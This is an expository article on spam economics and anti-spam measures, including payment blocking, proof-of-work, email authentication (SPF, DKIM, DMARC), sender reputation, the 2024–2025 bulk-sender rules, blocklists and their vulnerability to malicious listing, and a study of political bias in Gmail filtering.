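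Spammers earned far less than they cost other people. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in costs for each dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it included costs outside the United States. Both figures are rough estimates, but they would have to be off by a factor of 100 for the revenue to match the costs.

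The low revenue also meant that a modest extra cost might ruin many spammers. Rao and Reiley warned, however, that proposals to impose such costs often overlook how well spammers adapt.

### Pressure on hosts and banks

Botnets still depended on some ordinary businesses. Several large ones had their master servers at McColo, a web-hosting company in California. In November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after a Washington Post reporter showed them evidence of this. By most counts, the world's spam fell by more than half almost immediately. The computers in the botnets were still infected but had lost contact with their controllers. Within about four months, the controllers had found other hosts or built new botnets, and spam was back at its earlier level.

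Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for a business that spammers would find harder to replace. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam. They visited websites covering 98% of those links and grouped the sites by how similar their pages were. They focused on sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and traced them to 45 sales organisations, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission.

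The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a separate card for each so that they could identify the bank that received the money. Card companies authorised 76 of the purchases, and the payments went to just 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled over 95% of the trade when weighted by spam volume.

| What the seller needs | Largest suppliers' share of the spam studied | How easily the seller can replace it |
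|---|---|---|
| A domain name | One Russian registrar, almost 40% | A new name can cost less than $1 |
| A web server | One Romanian company, just over 10% | Thousands of companies offer hosting, and 1,000 hijacked computers cost between $5 and $200 |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks, over 95% | A new account takes days or weeks and requires checks |

The researchers did not buy from every website, so the 95% figure assumes that each sales organisation used the same bank for all its sites. Their purchases fit this assumption with two exceptions. When they bought from the main organisations again over the next four months, many had switched banks, but only one new bank appeared.

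Levchenko and colleagues proposed a financial blocklist. Banks that issue cards to Americans would refuse certain kinds of online payment to the banks on the list. Investigators could make a test purchase and update the list faster than a seller could open a new account. With email blocklists, by contrast, a spammer could get a new address before most receivers had refused the old one.

Brand owners and card companies soon tried a narrower version. They made test purchases and complained about individual sellers, whose banks then closed their accounts. Damon McCoy and other researchers from the same group tracked the closures and reported in 2012 that they had seriously disrupted the trade in counterfeit software and medicines. One spammer complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and that some sales organisations were lucky to get half their payments through. Sellers began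 screening customers more carefully to keep out investigators, but lost real sales as a result.

This pressure worked because Visa and Mastercard had so few competitors. Post had defended email blocklists by arguing that people could choose among many, but a merchant refused by both card networks had almost no alternative. The legal basis for the pressure was also uncertain, since some of the goods, as Levchenko and colleagues noted, might have been legal to sell in the countries where the banks operated.

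### Making the sender's computer work

Another approach was to raise the cost of every message. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested that a sender should have to solve a computational puzzle for each email. Adam Back independently invented the best-known version, hashcash, in 1997. If Anna's friend writes to her under this system, it works as follows:

1. The friend's computer combines Anna's address, the time and a number it can vary.
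2. It runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random.
3. If the string does not start with the required number of zeros, the computer changes the number and tries again.
4. Once it succeeds, it attaches the solution to the email. Anna's computer can check the solution by running the hash function once.

Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, so twenty take about a million attempts on average. A friend sending one email would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would have to solve a separate puzzle for each of a million recipients.

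Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be under two sets of assumptions. A spammer who bought computers would need to earn about $2 a day from each to cover costs and a modest salary. If advertisers paid a tenth of a cent per message, as they once had, each computer could earn that by sending 2,000 messages a day. To keep it below that number, the puzzle would have to take at least 43 of the day's 86,400 seconds.

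The other calculation assumed that spammers had hijacked a million computers and paid nothing for them. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To keep spam down to 1% of that volume, each hijacked computer could send no more than 250 messages a day, so each puzzle had to take 346 seconds. An average honest computer sent about 60 messages a day, excluding mailing lists, and would have spent nearly six hours a day on the puzzles.

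Many senders sent far more mail than average. Laurie and Clayton's first version, from May 2004, used a day's records from about 50,000 customers of the British provider. A limit of 250 messages a day would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending some of their mail. But bots can work around the clock, whereas people may switch on a computer only when they want to write. When the same limit was spread evenly over the day, at about 11 messages an hour, it affected 13% of customers. The system would only have delayed mail for some of them, because they could have left their computers on and let the messages wait.

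Storm's sales figures later weakened the calculation for purchased computers. A spammer earning $3.93 per million messages could not have paid close to a tenth of a cent per message, and a half-second puzzle would have made it unprofitable to buy computers for sending spam. The calculation for hijacked computers did not depend on the price of spam and remained the stronger objection.

Back replied that people could require puzzles only from strangers. Anna's friends could then write to her without solving a puzzle, and twenty enquiries to removal firms would take just under two hours of computing even at the harder setting. Laurie (2004) accepted in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the results but said it introduced many complications.

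In 2006 Debin Liu and Jean Camp proposed giving harder puzzles to senders with bad reputations. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* doubted this would work because there were so many hijacked machines. The proposal's effectiveness depends largely on how fast a new bot acquires a bad reputation. If a blocklist caught the bot after an hour and a half, as often happened with Storm, it could have solved only about 15 of the 346-second puzzles. But a bot sending so slowly might take much longer to detect, and other hijacked computers could solve puzzles for it without sending mail themselves.

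### Bonds and certified mail

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed in 2004 that people emailing strangers should put money at risk instead of spending computing time. Under their system of attention bonds, a recipient might set a bond of five cents for senders she did not know. A sender would deposit that amount with a third party before she read the message. She could take the money if the message had wasted her time, or let the sender have it back.

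If 2% of recipients kept the bond, an honest sender would pay an average of a tenth of a cent per message. If 90% kept it, as they might with spam, the average would be 4.5 cents, more than 10,000 times what Storm's owners earned from each message. The bond also paid recipients for their attention and let them judge each message after reading it.

Real payments for email had practical drawbacks. They would have required a cheap worldwide payment system, and some recipients would have kept the money even from senders they were glad to hear from. A bot might also have spent the money of the infected computer's owner, although the owner would at least have learned from an unexpected bill that something was wrong. Laurie and Clayton observed that almost nobody wanted real payments for email except those who hoped to collect a handling fee.

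A much simpler form of payment reached the market. In 2006 America Online (AOL) adopted CertifiedEmail, a service run by Goodmail. Goodmail checked a business's identity and sending record, then charged it between about a quarter of a cent and one cent per message. AOL let these messages past its spam filters and marked them as certified. At the lower price, a shop would have paid $250 to email 100,000 customers.

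Spammers could ignore the service and keep sending ordinary email for free, so it did not change their break-even point. It mainly offered legitimate businesses protection from AOL's mistakes. Goodmail and AOL shared the fee, and recipients got none of it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the campaign group MoveOn organised a coalition against the plan. They argued that once AOL earned money from guaranteed delivery, it would have less reason to make free delivery reliable, and that small charities would suffer most. AOL promised to keep its free service for reputable bulk senders and offered eligible non-profits a free equivalent to certified mail. That April, AOL's servers began rejecting emails containing the coalition's web address. AOL blamed a software fault and corrected it. Goodmail closed in early 2011.

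## Sender authentication, reputation and bulk-mail rules since 2003

The FTC advised against a do-not-email registry in 2004, saying that the industry first needed a reliable way to establish where messages came from. Engineers were already working on one. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) dates from 2003, and the IETF published DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) in 2007. In 2012 Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, PayPal and other companies announced Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC), which builds on SPF and DKIM.

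Together these systems let a receiver identify which domain is responsible for a message and judge the message partly by that domain's record. Since 2024 the largest mailbox providers have required bulk senders to use all three.

### How one newsletter passes

Suppose the shop owns the domain shop.example and pays a mailing company, which owns mailer.example, to send its newsletter. Anna sees the sender as news@shop.example. The message also has a return address for error reports, bounces@mailer.example, which most email programs don't show her. Her provider makes three checks.

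1. **SPF.** The mailing company has published a list in the DNS of the IP addresses that may send mail with its return address. The provider finds the connecting machine's address on the list, so the message passes SPF for mailer.example.
2. **DKIM.** The mailing company has added a digital signature that names shop.example. It made the signature with a secret key, and the shop has published the matching public key in the DNS. The provider uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message. The message passes DKIM for shop.example.
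3. **DMARC.** The provider compares these two domains with the one in the visible "From" address. At least one must match. The return address does not, but the signature does, so the message passes DMARC.

The last check is necessary because SPF and DKIM do not verify the address Anna sees. A fraudster could use his own domain for the return address and the signature but put news@shop.example in the "From" line. His message would pass SPF and DKIM but fail DMARC. An honest newsletter also fails DMARC if the mailing company signs it only as mailer.example.

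A domain owner can choose how closely the domains must match, or "align". Relaxed alignment lets offers.shop.example match shop.example because both belong to the same organisation, while strict alignment requires identical names. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, report that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

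In its DMARC record, the shop also states how it would like receivers to treat messages that fail. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" means the shop considers such messages suspicious, and "reject" means it considers them forgeries. The shop can ask for regular reports on all mail that uses its domain. Herr and Levine advise owners to start with "none" and use the reports to find legitimate mail that fails, perhaps from a forgotten server.

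The policy is only a request, and the receiver makes the final decision. Under the current standard, a receiver must not refuse a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject". If it has no other evidence, it should treat the message as suspicious. But Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make such allowances. According to Yahoo's *FAQs*, which predate the current standard, Yahoo refuses any message that fails under a "reject" policy.

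The IETF published DMARC as a Proposed Standard, the first of its two standards levels, on 20 May 2026. By then Gmail and Yahoo had been requiring DMARC of bulk senders for more than two years. The previous specification, published in 2015, was not a standard. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) lists the main changes, including a way for domain owners to set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist.

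### Forwarded mail and authenticated spam

Authentication can fail when a message takes an indirect route. Say Anna gave the shop an address that her old university lets graduates keep, and the university forwards her mail to Gmail. The connection to Gmail then comes from the university's server, which is not on the mailing company's list, so SPF fails. If the university doesn't alter the message, the signature is still valid, which is enough for the newsletter to pass DMARC.

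Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often add a footer or a subject-line tag, which invalidates the signature. Suppose Anna belongs to a gardening list, and another member, Ben, posts from a domain with a "reject" policy. The list's server can pass SPF only for the list's own domain, and the footer has broken Ben's signature, so Anna's provider refuses the message. If this happens repeatedly, the list's software may mark Anna's address as dead and unsubscribe her.

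For this reason, the standard advises against a "reject" policy for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. Large consumer mail services adopted such policies anyway about ten years ago. Mailing list operators had to adapt, usually by replacing the author's address in the "From" line with one of the list's own. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established.

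Engineers also tried to fix the problem with the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). Each server that forwarded a message would record the authentication results it had seen and sign that record. Anna's provider could then learn that Ben's message had passed before the list changed it. But a dishonest forwarder could sign a false record, so the provider also needed to know which forwarders to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) recommends ending the experiment because nobody managed to build a reputation system for forwarders across the internet. Most early users of ARC kept their own lists of trusted forwarders instead.

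Spammers can also authenticate their mail. A spammer who registers cheap-lamps.example can publish an SPF list, sign every message and set a "reject" policy, and the messages will pass all the checks because they come from cheap-lamps.example. DMARC also doesn't stop a sender from using a domain that looks like the shop's, or from writing "Lamp Shop Customer Service" as the name beside an unrelated address.

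Some spammers exploit another domain's good reputation through DKIM replay. They get a reputable service to sign one message, then send copies to a huge number of people. The signature remains valid because the text has not changed. Engineers are developing a successor, DKIM2, which would also sign each message's source and destination to make such copying detectable.

People saw the weakness of authentication early. Barry Shein, who spoke at a spam conference at MIT in 2003, recalls asking whether spammers would learn to authenticate their mail, so that he would know only that it came from "Phishing R Us, Inc". He was told that reputation systems would deal with them. Mike, replying to Shein on a network operators' mailing list in 2025, complained that outsiders still could not tell how the large providers' systems worked.

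### How senders acquire a reputation

A sender's reputation is a receiver's estimate of how that sender will behave, based on its record. Receivers don't publish their formulas, but Spamhaus' *How does email reputation work?* (2022) describes the main factors. Spamhaus sells reputation data, so it has an interest in convincing people that reputation matters, though receivers' own advice to senders is similar.

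- **Complaints.** Many recipients report the sender's messages as spam.
- **Spamtraps.** Mail to one suggests that the sender bought or collected its list, or has not maintained it.
- **Bounces.** Many messages to addresses that don't exist also suggest a bad or outdated list.
- **Engagement.** Opening messages and clicking on links are signs that recipients want them.
- **Volume.** A sudden jump may mean that someone has hijacked the sender's machine.

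Spamhaus says that a domain's reputation now matters more than an IP address's. IPv6 offers so many addresses that criminals can discard one after each campaign. Authentication makes the change possible, because without it a receiver that judged mail by domain would penalize the domain's owner for messages others forged in its name.

A new domain has no record, so a receiver cannot easily tell an honest newcomer from a spammer who has just abandoned an old domain. Giving every new domain little trust means spammers gain less by abandoning a bad one, but it also burdens honest newcomers. Spamhaus advises newcomers to write first to small groups of recipients who are likely to respond well, and to send more only as results allow. It also warns that a reputation is much easier to damage than to repair, and says this is deliberate.

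Small businesses often send through a mailing company's established IP addresses to avoid having to build a reputation from scratch, but each sender's behaviour then affects the others. Suppose ten shops each send 10,000 messages from one address. Nine of them receive five complaints each, a rate of 0.05%. The tenth has bought a list and receives 300. The address then has 345 complaints for 100,000 messages, or 0.345%, and a receiver that used this combined rate would treat the nine careful shops as bad senders.

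If each shop signs with its own domain, the receiver can separate their records, though it may still consider the IP address. Yahoo considers the reputation of the IP address, the domain, the links in the message and the wider network. It advises senders to use separate IP addresses for advertisements and for messages such as receipts, so that complaints about the advertisements don't delay the other messages. According to Generator Labs' *Gmail and Yahoo Bulk Sender Rules*, the reputation data Microsoft shares with senders covers individual IP addresses.

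Senders can learn about complaints through feedback loops. When a Yahoo user reports a message as spam, Yahoo sends a copy to the sender if the sender has enrolled its signing domain. The shop can then take that user off its list. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describes a less detailed service, in which a sender labels its campaigns and sees the complaint rate for each. The shop might learn that its Christmas mailing was unpopular, but not that Anna complained.

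Google's page also describes four reputation ratings, from "bad" to "high". *Google Postmaster Tools*, a guide by the mailing company Customer.io, says that Google replaced these ratings in early 2026 with a report on whether senders comply with its rules. The old ratings would have been useful to a shop that meets every listed rule but whose mail still lands in the spam folder.

### Calculating the complaint rate

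Gmail tells senders to keep their complaint rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Google calculates the rate each day as

complaint rate = messages reported as spam ÷ messages delivered to the inbox.

The denominator leaves out messages that Gmail itself filed as spam, unless the recipient moved them out of spam. It also counts only recipients whom Google considers "engaged", a term the page does not define. In the following invented figures, every recipient is engaged.

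| Day | Sent to Gmail | Delivered to inboxes | Complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mailing | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% |
| An unpopular mailing | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60 | 0.3% |
| After Gmail starts filtering | 20,000 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.06% |

On the ordinary day, one in 500 recipients complained, which was twice the recommended rate. Another 20 complaints would have taken the shop to the limit.

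The last row shows why a low rate can mislead. Gmail has filed 15,000 copies as spam and delivered the rest, mostly to people who usually open the newsletter. Few of them complain, so the rate falls well below the target even if the newsletter is just as unpopular as before. Google acknowledges that heavy filtering can make the rate look low, and that the rate can drop to zero after a period of many complaints.

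Chance also affects small senders more. A shop that delivers 1,000 messages a day and averages two complaints will get three or more on about one day in three, which is enough to reach the 0.3% limit. A shop that delivers 20,000 messages a day with the same average complaint rate would almost never reach the limit by chance. Google may withhold data on days when a sender's volume is low, which protects users' privacy but can leave a small shop unsure of its complaint rate.

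### The rules of February 2024

*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced in October 2023 that Gmail would set rules for bulk senders the following year. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. Most of the requirements had long been good practice, but now mail from senders who ignored them might not be delivered.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* apply some rules to everyone who writes to a personal Gmail account. Senders must use SPF or DKIM, encrypt the connection, format messages properly and keep complaints below 0.3%. Their machine's name and IP address must also match in the DNS. Those who send 5,000 or more messages a day have extra duties:

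- They must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, though a DMARC policy of "none" is enough.
- The "From" address must match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM.
- Marketing messages must offer one-click unsubscribe and contain a visible unsubscribe link.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends "close to 5,000 messages or more" to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all messages from the same main domain together, so 2,500 from shop.example and 2,500 from offers.shop.example reach the threshold. A sender that reaches it once, for example with a single Christmas mailing, permanently remains a bulk sender and has to follow the stricter rules.

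Google's way of counting also affects services that send mail for many people. The woman looking for a removal firm sends only 20 messages. If an AI company sent such requests from its own domain, 250 customers like her could reach the threshold in a day, provided all the firms used personal Gmail accounts. The rules don't apply to mail sent to Google Workspace accounts, the version that employers buy.

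Yahoo defines a bulk sender as one that sends "a significant volume" of mail, but does not publish a threshold. It includes forged messages when it examines a domain's mail, so a small firm whose name is popular with forgers might attract attention through mail it never sent. Yahoo advises such firms to adopt a "quarantine" or "reject" policy. Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements* lists Yahoo's complaint limit as 0.3%, the same as Gmail's.

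### One-click unsubscribe

Many newsletters already had an unsubscribe link, but it might lead to a page that asked Anna to log in or choose from a list of options. One-click unsubscribe moves the button into her email program. It works as follows:

1. The shop adds two hidden headers to the newsletter. One contains a web address specific to Anna's subscription, and the other indicates that a single request to that address is enough.
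2. The shop's DKIM signature covers both headers, so nobody can change the address on the way.
3. Gmail shows an unsubscribe button beside the shop's name.
4. When Anna presses it, Gmail sends the request and the shop removes her from that list.

Google and Yahoo expect senders to honor an unsubscribe request within two days, while CAN-SPAM allows ten business days. The request must also succeed, and Google holds the sender responsible even if the sender's own security service blocks it by mistake as unwanted automated traffic.

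The rule applies to marketing but not to receipts or password resets, and the shop may keep sending Anna its other newsletters. Gmail also shows the button only if the message passes its eligibility checks. These checks are reasonable because a fraudulent sender could use the request to learn that an address is active, but they mean that people get the easiest way to unsubscribe from the senders they least need protection from.

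### Enforcement by Gmail and Microsoft

Google first returned temporary errors with details of what was wrong. In April 2024 it started to reject some of the mail that didn't meet its requirements, and it gave senders that already had an unsubscribe link until June to add the one-click version. In November 2025 Google announced that it was increasing enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) points out that the requirements had not changed.

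Google's penalties depend on which rule a sender breaks. According to its FAQ, Google may refuse messages that lack proper authentication, encryption or formatting, or file them as spam. The only penalty the FAQ lists for too many spam complaints, a missing one-click unsubscribe button or an ignored unsubscribe request is the loss of "mitigation", Google's help with delivery problems. A sender with too many complaints can ask for this help again once its complaint rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

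Complaints still affect delivery. Google says that rates above 0.1% already make mail less likely to reach the inbox, and that the effect increases with the rate. But this effect is gradual and harder for a sender to see than the specific error it gets for breaking a technical rule. The FAQ is also inconsistent about DMARC. It lists loss of support as the only consequence of having no DMARC record, yet describes an error code for slowing down such a sender's mail.

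On 2 April 2025, Microsoft announced that domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer email services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, would have to pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC from 5 May (Puneeth, 2025, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*). The rules set no complaint limit. In its separate *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Microsoft asks for an unsubscribe method that is easy to find and use, but does not ask for one-click unsubscribing.

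Microsoft first planned to send failing messages to the junk folder and refuse them later. On 29 April, less than a week before the deadline, it decided to skip the junk-folder stage and refuse them. Its stated reason, quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*, was to "remove any confusion on why a message was in the junk folder". A refusal gives the sender an error code, but the recipient can no longer find the message in her junk folder.

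Microsoft did not update its instructions consistently. Egressif, which sells email services, noticed that the announcement contained both the old plan and the new one. Microsoft's policy page still says that failing messages go to the junk folder first, while its *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains why Microsoft refuses them.

A sender may not know what to fix even when the error code is clear. In the comments on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, one sender wrote that Outlook.com was refusing its mail for inadequate authentication even though SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed, and that the problem was critical to its business. Another user suggested that the domains did not match. That would be a common cause, but a message passes DMARC only if its domains match, so the suggestion did not fit the sender's account.

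### What the rules changed

The clearest result is a decline in unauthenticated mail. Help Net Security's *Google unveils stricter anti-spam rules for bulk email senders* reports Kumaran's statement in October 2023 that Gmail users were receiving 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. This drop came after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, but before the bulk-sender rules. Google later reported a further 65% drop in 2024, or 265 billion fewer messages. Both figures come from Google, which wrote the rules and wants people to see them as a success, and outsiders cannot check them against Gmail's records.

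Still, many senders plausibly complied. Losing access to its Gmail customers would hurt a business much more than setting up authentication, and Google can easily measure the change. Postmastery's benchmark also shows that Google was refusing very little commercial mail soon after it began rejecting messages, though that could partly reflect gentle enforcement. Generator Labs wrote in September 2026 that most remaining failures came from mail that senders had never fully authenticated. The company sells monitoring to such senders and gives no figures.

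Google's percentages for the fall in unauthenticated mail combine changes that help recipients with changes that do not, so they do not measure how much unwanted mail people receive. If the shop adds a signature to a newsletter that Anna dislikes, the count of unauthenticated messages falls by one, but she still receives the newsletter. The count also falls by one if Gmail refuses a forged bank notice, which leaves Anna better off, or if it refuses a message from her local choir because the volunteer treasurer has never heard of SPF.

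Kumaran said that authentication had helped Gmail block billions of malicious messages "with higher precision". There is good reason to expect this, because a receiver that knows which mail is really from a bank can be stricter with the rest. To confirm it, Google would have to show that it caught more unwanted mail without losing more legitimate mail. Its 99.9% figure for blocked spam does not measure how much legitimate mail was lost.

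Spammers do not seem to have given up. Kaspersky classed 45.60% of the world's email as spam in 2023, 47.27% in 2024 and 44.99% in 2025. These figures include messages that receivers blocked, so inboxes could have improved while spam's share of email stayed much the same. Authentication also did little to hinder the spam that *Shining Light into the Tunnel* traced through household connections.

One-click unsubscribe probably made a more direct difference to recipients. Someone who uses it to leave ten weekly newsletters avoids about 520 messages a year if the senders honour the requests. Complaint rates are an unreliable measure of this benefit, because they also fall when Gmail filters more heavily. A better test would be to follow the same mailboxes before and after a rule takes effect and ask their owners which messages they wanted, including those Gmail refused or filed as spam.

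## Large mailbox providers, wrongly blocked mail and appeals since 2010

A shop can check its newsletter against Google's published rules, but it cannot inspect the filter that sorts the newsletter into a recipient's inbox or spam folder. Gamba and colleagues date the move to private filters to the mid-2000s, when botnets were sending constantly varied messages from huge numbers of machines. Providers responded with classifiers, programs that learn to recognise spam from large collections of past messages. Classifiers improve with more data, so the largest providers gained an advantage that increased as they grew. By the early 2010s, Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo could train far better filters than smaller operators.

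Anyone can check whether an address is on a DNS blocklist, but a classifier has no such list to check because it evaluates each message separately, using many signals.

Gamba and colleagues argue that this change is why the organised capacity to contest filtering collapsed even as inboxes improved. They argue that outsiders can contest a filter only if they can judge messages without the provider's cooperation, have their own systems on which to apply those judgments, and have a formal way to challenge decisions. In 1998 an administrator could see who was sending spam, list the source and let other servers use the list. Once good filtering depended on data from millions of mailboxes, outsiders could still publish lists, but they could not match the big providers' filters or see how those filters worked.

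Gamba and colleagues leave open whether inboxes could have improved without this loss, but they point out that uBlock Origin, an ad blocker that uses volunteers' lists, blocks far more advertising than Google's own filter in Chrome. Volunteers would find spam much harder to judge than advertisements, however, because anyone can inspect the advertisements on a web page, while much of the evidence against a spammer is in other people's mailboxes.

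The word "collapsed" may also make the older system sound better than it was. MAPS kept its full list confidential, and ORBS listed networks without notice. Gamba and colleagues themselves cite critics who called some early blocking "digital redlining" because it shut out entire regions or providers.

### Blocklists still in use

Many mail receivers still use blocklists. *HADES Attack*, a 2025 conference paper by Li, Lu and colleagues, examined 190 million bounce messages that the Chinese email company Coremail had collected over 15 months. Receivers at 307,244 domains named a blocklist when they refused mail. That is roughly one in ten of the about three million domains that Coremail's customers had written to, but the true share may be higher because some receivers refuse mail without naming the list. Among the 100 domains that got the most mail, 53 used a blocklist.

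Among the domains that named a blocklist, more than 90% used Spamhaus, about 95% relied on a single list, and 60.54% had mail servers run by Microsoft's outlook.com. These figures don't measure shares of the world's mailboxes, but they show that blocklist use now depends heavily on one list operator and one mail host. That leaves far less choice than Post's defence required.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could get an innocent sender listed. Suppose someone wants to harm the lamp shop.

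1. He finds the address of a spamtrap. The researchers identified 140,449 domains whose mail went to Spamhaus's traps.
2. He enters an address at one of these domains in the shop's newsletter form.
3. The shop's server sends a confirmation message to the trap.
4. He repeats this until the blocklist operator's software lists the server.
5. Receivers that use the list refuse all mail from that server, including receipts.

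The researchers tried this only on servers they had set up themselves. Fourteen blocklists added the servers, Spamhaus in as little as three minutes and the slowest within 24 hours. The entries lasted 7 to 30 days. Three operators, including Spamhaus, listed the researchers' domains even when the SPF and DKIM records were bogus, so an attacker could probably get a domain listed by forging mail from it. Five of the 14 operators acknowledged the problem, but only one said it was willing to fix it.

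These tests show how easily a listing can be wrong, but they don't measure how often listings are wrong. A wrong listing can also lead to the loss of a domain as well as mail, because four registries, which together manage 51 domain endings, delete domains that appear on certain blocklists.

Some network operators would like more blocklists to choose from. In a mailing-list post, Jeroen (2026) praised Spamhaus but wanted other trusted lists as well, and suggested that a person review new entries before a network acts on them.

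### Who belongs to M3AAWG

Gamba and colleagues claim that an industry forum, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), sets the criteria for reaching inboxes, and that senders cannot join it. The group's application form partly supports this. M3AAWG charges for membership, and its board must accept every new member and renew each membership annually. The board also considers applicants' public positions on fighting abuse.

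But M3AAWG does admit senders. Its Senders Committee wrote a free guide to good practice, M3AAWG (2026). M3AAWG's *Documents for Senders and ESPs* is a collection for bulk mailers and the companies that send on their behalf. The group says its full list of members is public.

M3AAWG also does not appear to decide who reaches the inbox. Its application form states, "We are not a deliverability or reputation forum." This is the group's own description, but it is consistent with the guide, which explains how senders can meet the major mailbox providers' requirements. Google announced and enforces its own complaint limit.

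Gamba and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that taking part requires resources most affected people lack. A choir can read the guide, but it is unlikely to pay dues or send its treasurer to meetings. Large email companies also still have their own trade coalition, which ESPC's *Join Us* dates to 2002, whereas small senders and recipients are mostly unorganised.

### How many messages a low error rate blocks

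Wrongly blocked messages add up even when the error rate is very low. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider receives 10 billion wanted messages a day, 20 of them for Anna.

| Share of wanted mail blocked | Messages lost per day | Anna's losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 73 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | About 7 |
| 0.01% | 1 million | Fewer than 1 |

Anna would have trouble finding her seven lost messages. If 45% of incoming mail is spam, and the filter catches 99.9% of it but misfiles 0.1% of wanted mail, then for every million messages, spam folders receive 449,550 spam messages and 550 wanted ones. Someone would have to check an average of 818 messages to find a wanted one, which would take about 27 minutes at two seconds each.

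An average error rate can also be low even when the mistakes fall mostly on a few senders. If a choir's server sent those 550 messages and the filter misfiled every one but no other mail, the error rate would still be 0.1%.

Mistakes are likely to be more common for small independent servers. The M3AAWG guide suggests that a new domain should increase its volume gradually over about six weeks, but a choir that emails its members twice a term sends too little mail to do this. Some blocklists also include entire blocks of addresses, so a small server can be blocked because of mail sent from neighbouring addresses. Li and colleagues found 3,304 domains that used UCEPROTECT, which operates blocklists of this kind.

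Senders also get less help diagnosing the problem now that Google has withdrawn its reputation ratings, which Gmail still uses internally, according to InboxAlly's *Google Postmaster Tools Update September 2025*. All this explains why small servers struggle, but doesn't measure how much of their mail goes missing. Recipients can offer only scattered examples, such as Ghanwani's (2025) complaint in *Worsening google service reputation and abuse* that mailing-list posts and replies from businesses were in Gmail's spam folder.

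Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. emailexpert's *The Red Flag Weekend* describes a malfunction that put Gmail's red warning banner on legitimate business mail. Users trusted the warning and reported the messages as spam, and those reports further damaged the senders' reputations.

### Campaign mail in three inboxes

A small organization such as a choir can do little to make a large provider explain its filter, whereas American political parties have sued, complained to regulators and gotten press coverage over Gmail's filtering.

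Much of the dispute goes back to an experiment at North Carolina State University. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues opened 102 email accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed them to emails from the two main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 campaign emails between July and November 2020.

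The researchers left 22 accounts at each provider untouched. In these, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook, by contrast, marked 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails. The age, ethnicity and gender that the researchers gave the fictitious account holders made no difference.

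To check whether the gap arose because the parties wrote different kinds of email, the researchers compared Republican and Democratic messages with similar features, such as length, capital letters and number of links, and then messages on similar topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

This matched the messages but not the senders' records. Two campaigns can send almost identical emails, one to people who signed up and the other to a bought list of addresses, and a filter that uses complaints and spamtraps will treat them differently. The researchers saw no need to adjust for whose servers sent the mail, because both parties mostly used large mailing companies, but this leaves out the reputation of each campaign's own domain. The experiment therefore shows a large gap at Gmail but does not establish a political motive. It also counts against the simple explanation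 that Republican mail was worse, since Outlook and Yahoo marked more of the Democratic mail as spam.

In the remaining accounts, the researchers tested whether a user could train the filter. Reading every message changed little. Moving messages between folders, which they did five times at five-day intervals, had a big effect at Gmail.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam | Gap in points |
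|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| All inbox mail moved to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
| All spam moved to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% | 5.3 |

A Republican supporter who never checked her spam folder would have missed about two-thirds of the campaign emails she had asked for, while one who kept moving them to her inbox would have ended up with nearly all of them there. Filtering at Outlook and Yahoo barely changed when the researchers moved messages out of spam, so users of those services had much less control.

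### The 2022 pilot and the Republican lawsuit

Google first responded with a pilot program that let political committees apply to exempt their mail from Gmail's spam detection. Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation* gives the pilot's dates as 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023. According to Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter*, Gmail would ask recipients whether they wanted to keep getting a sender's mail, and the mail would continue unless they opted out.

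Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) interpreted the rules to mean that Gmail would rely more on each user's own filter and less on the one it applies to everyone. This made some sense, since training by individual users had nearly closed the gap in the experiment.

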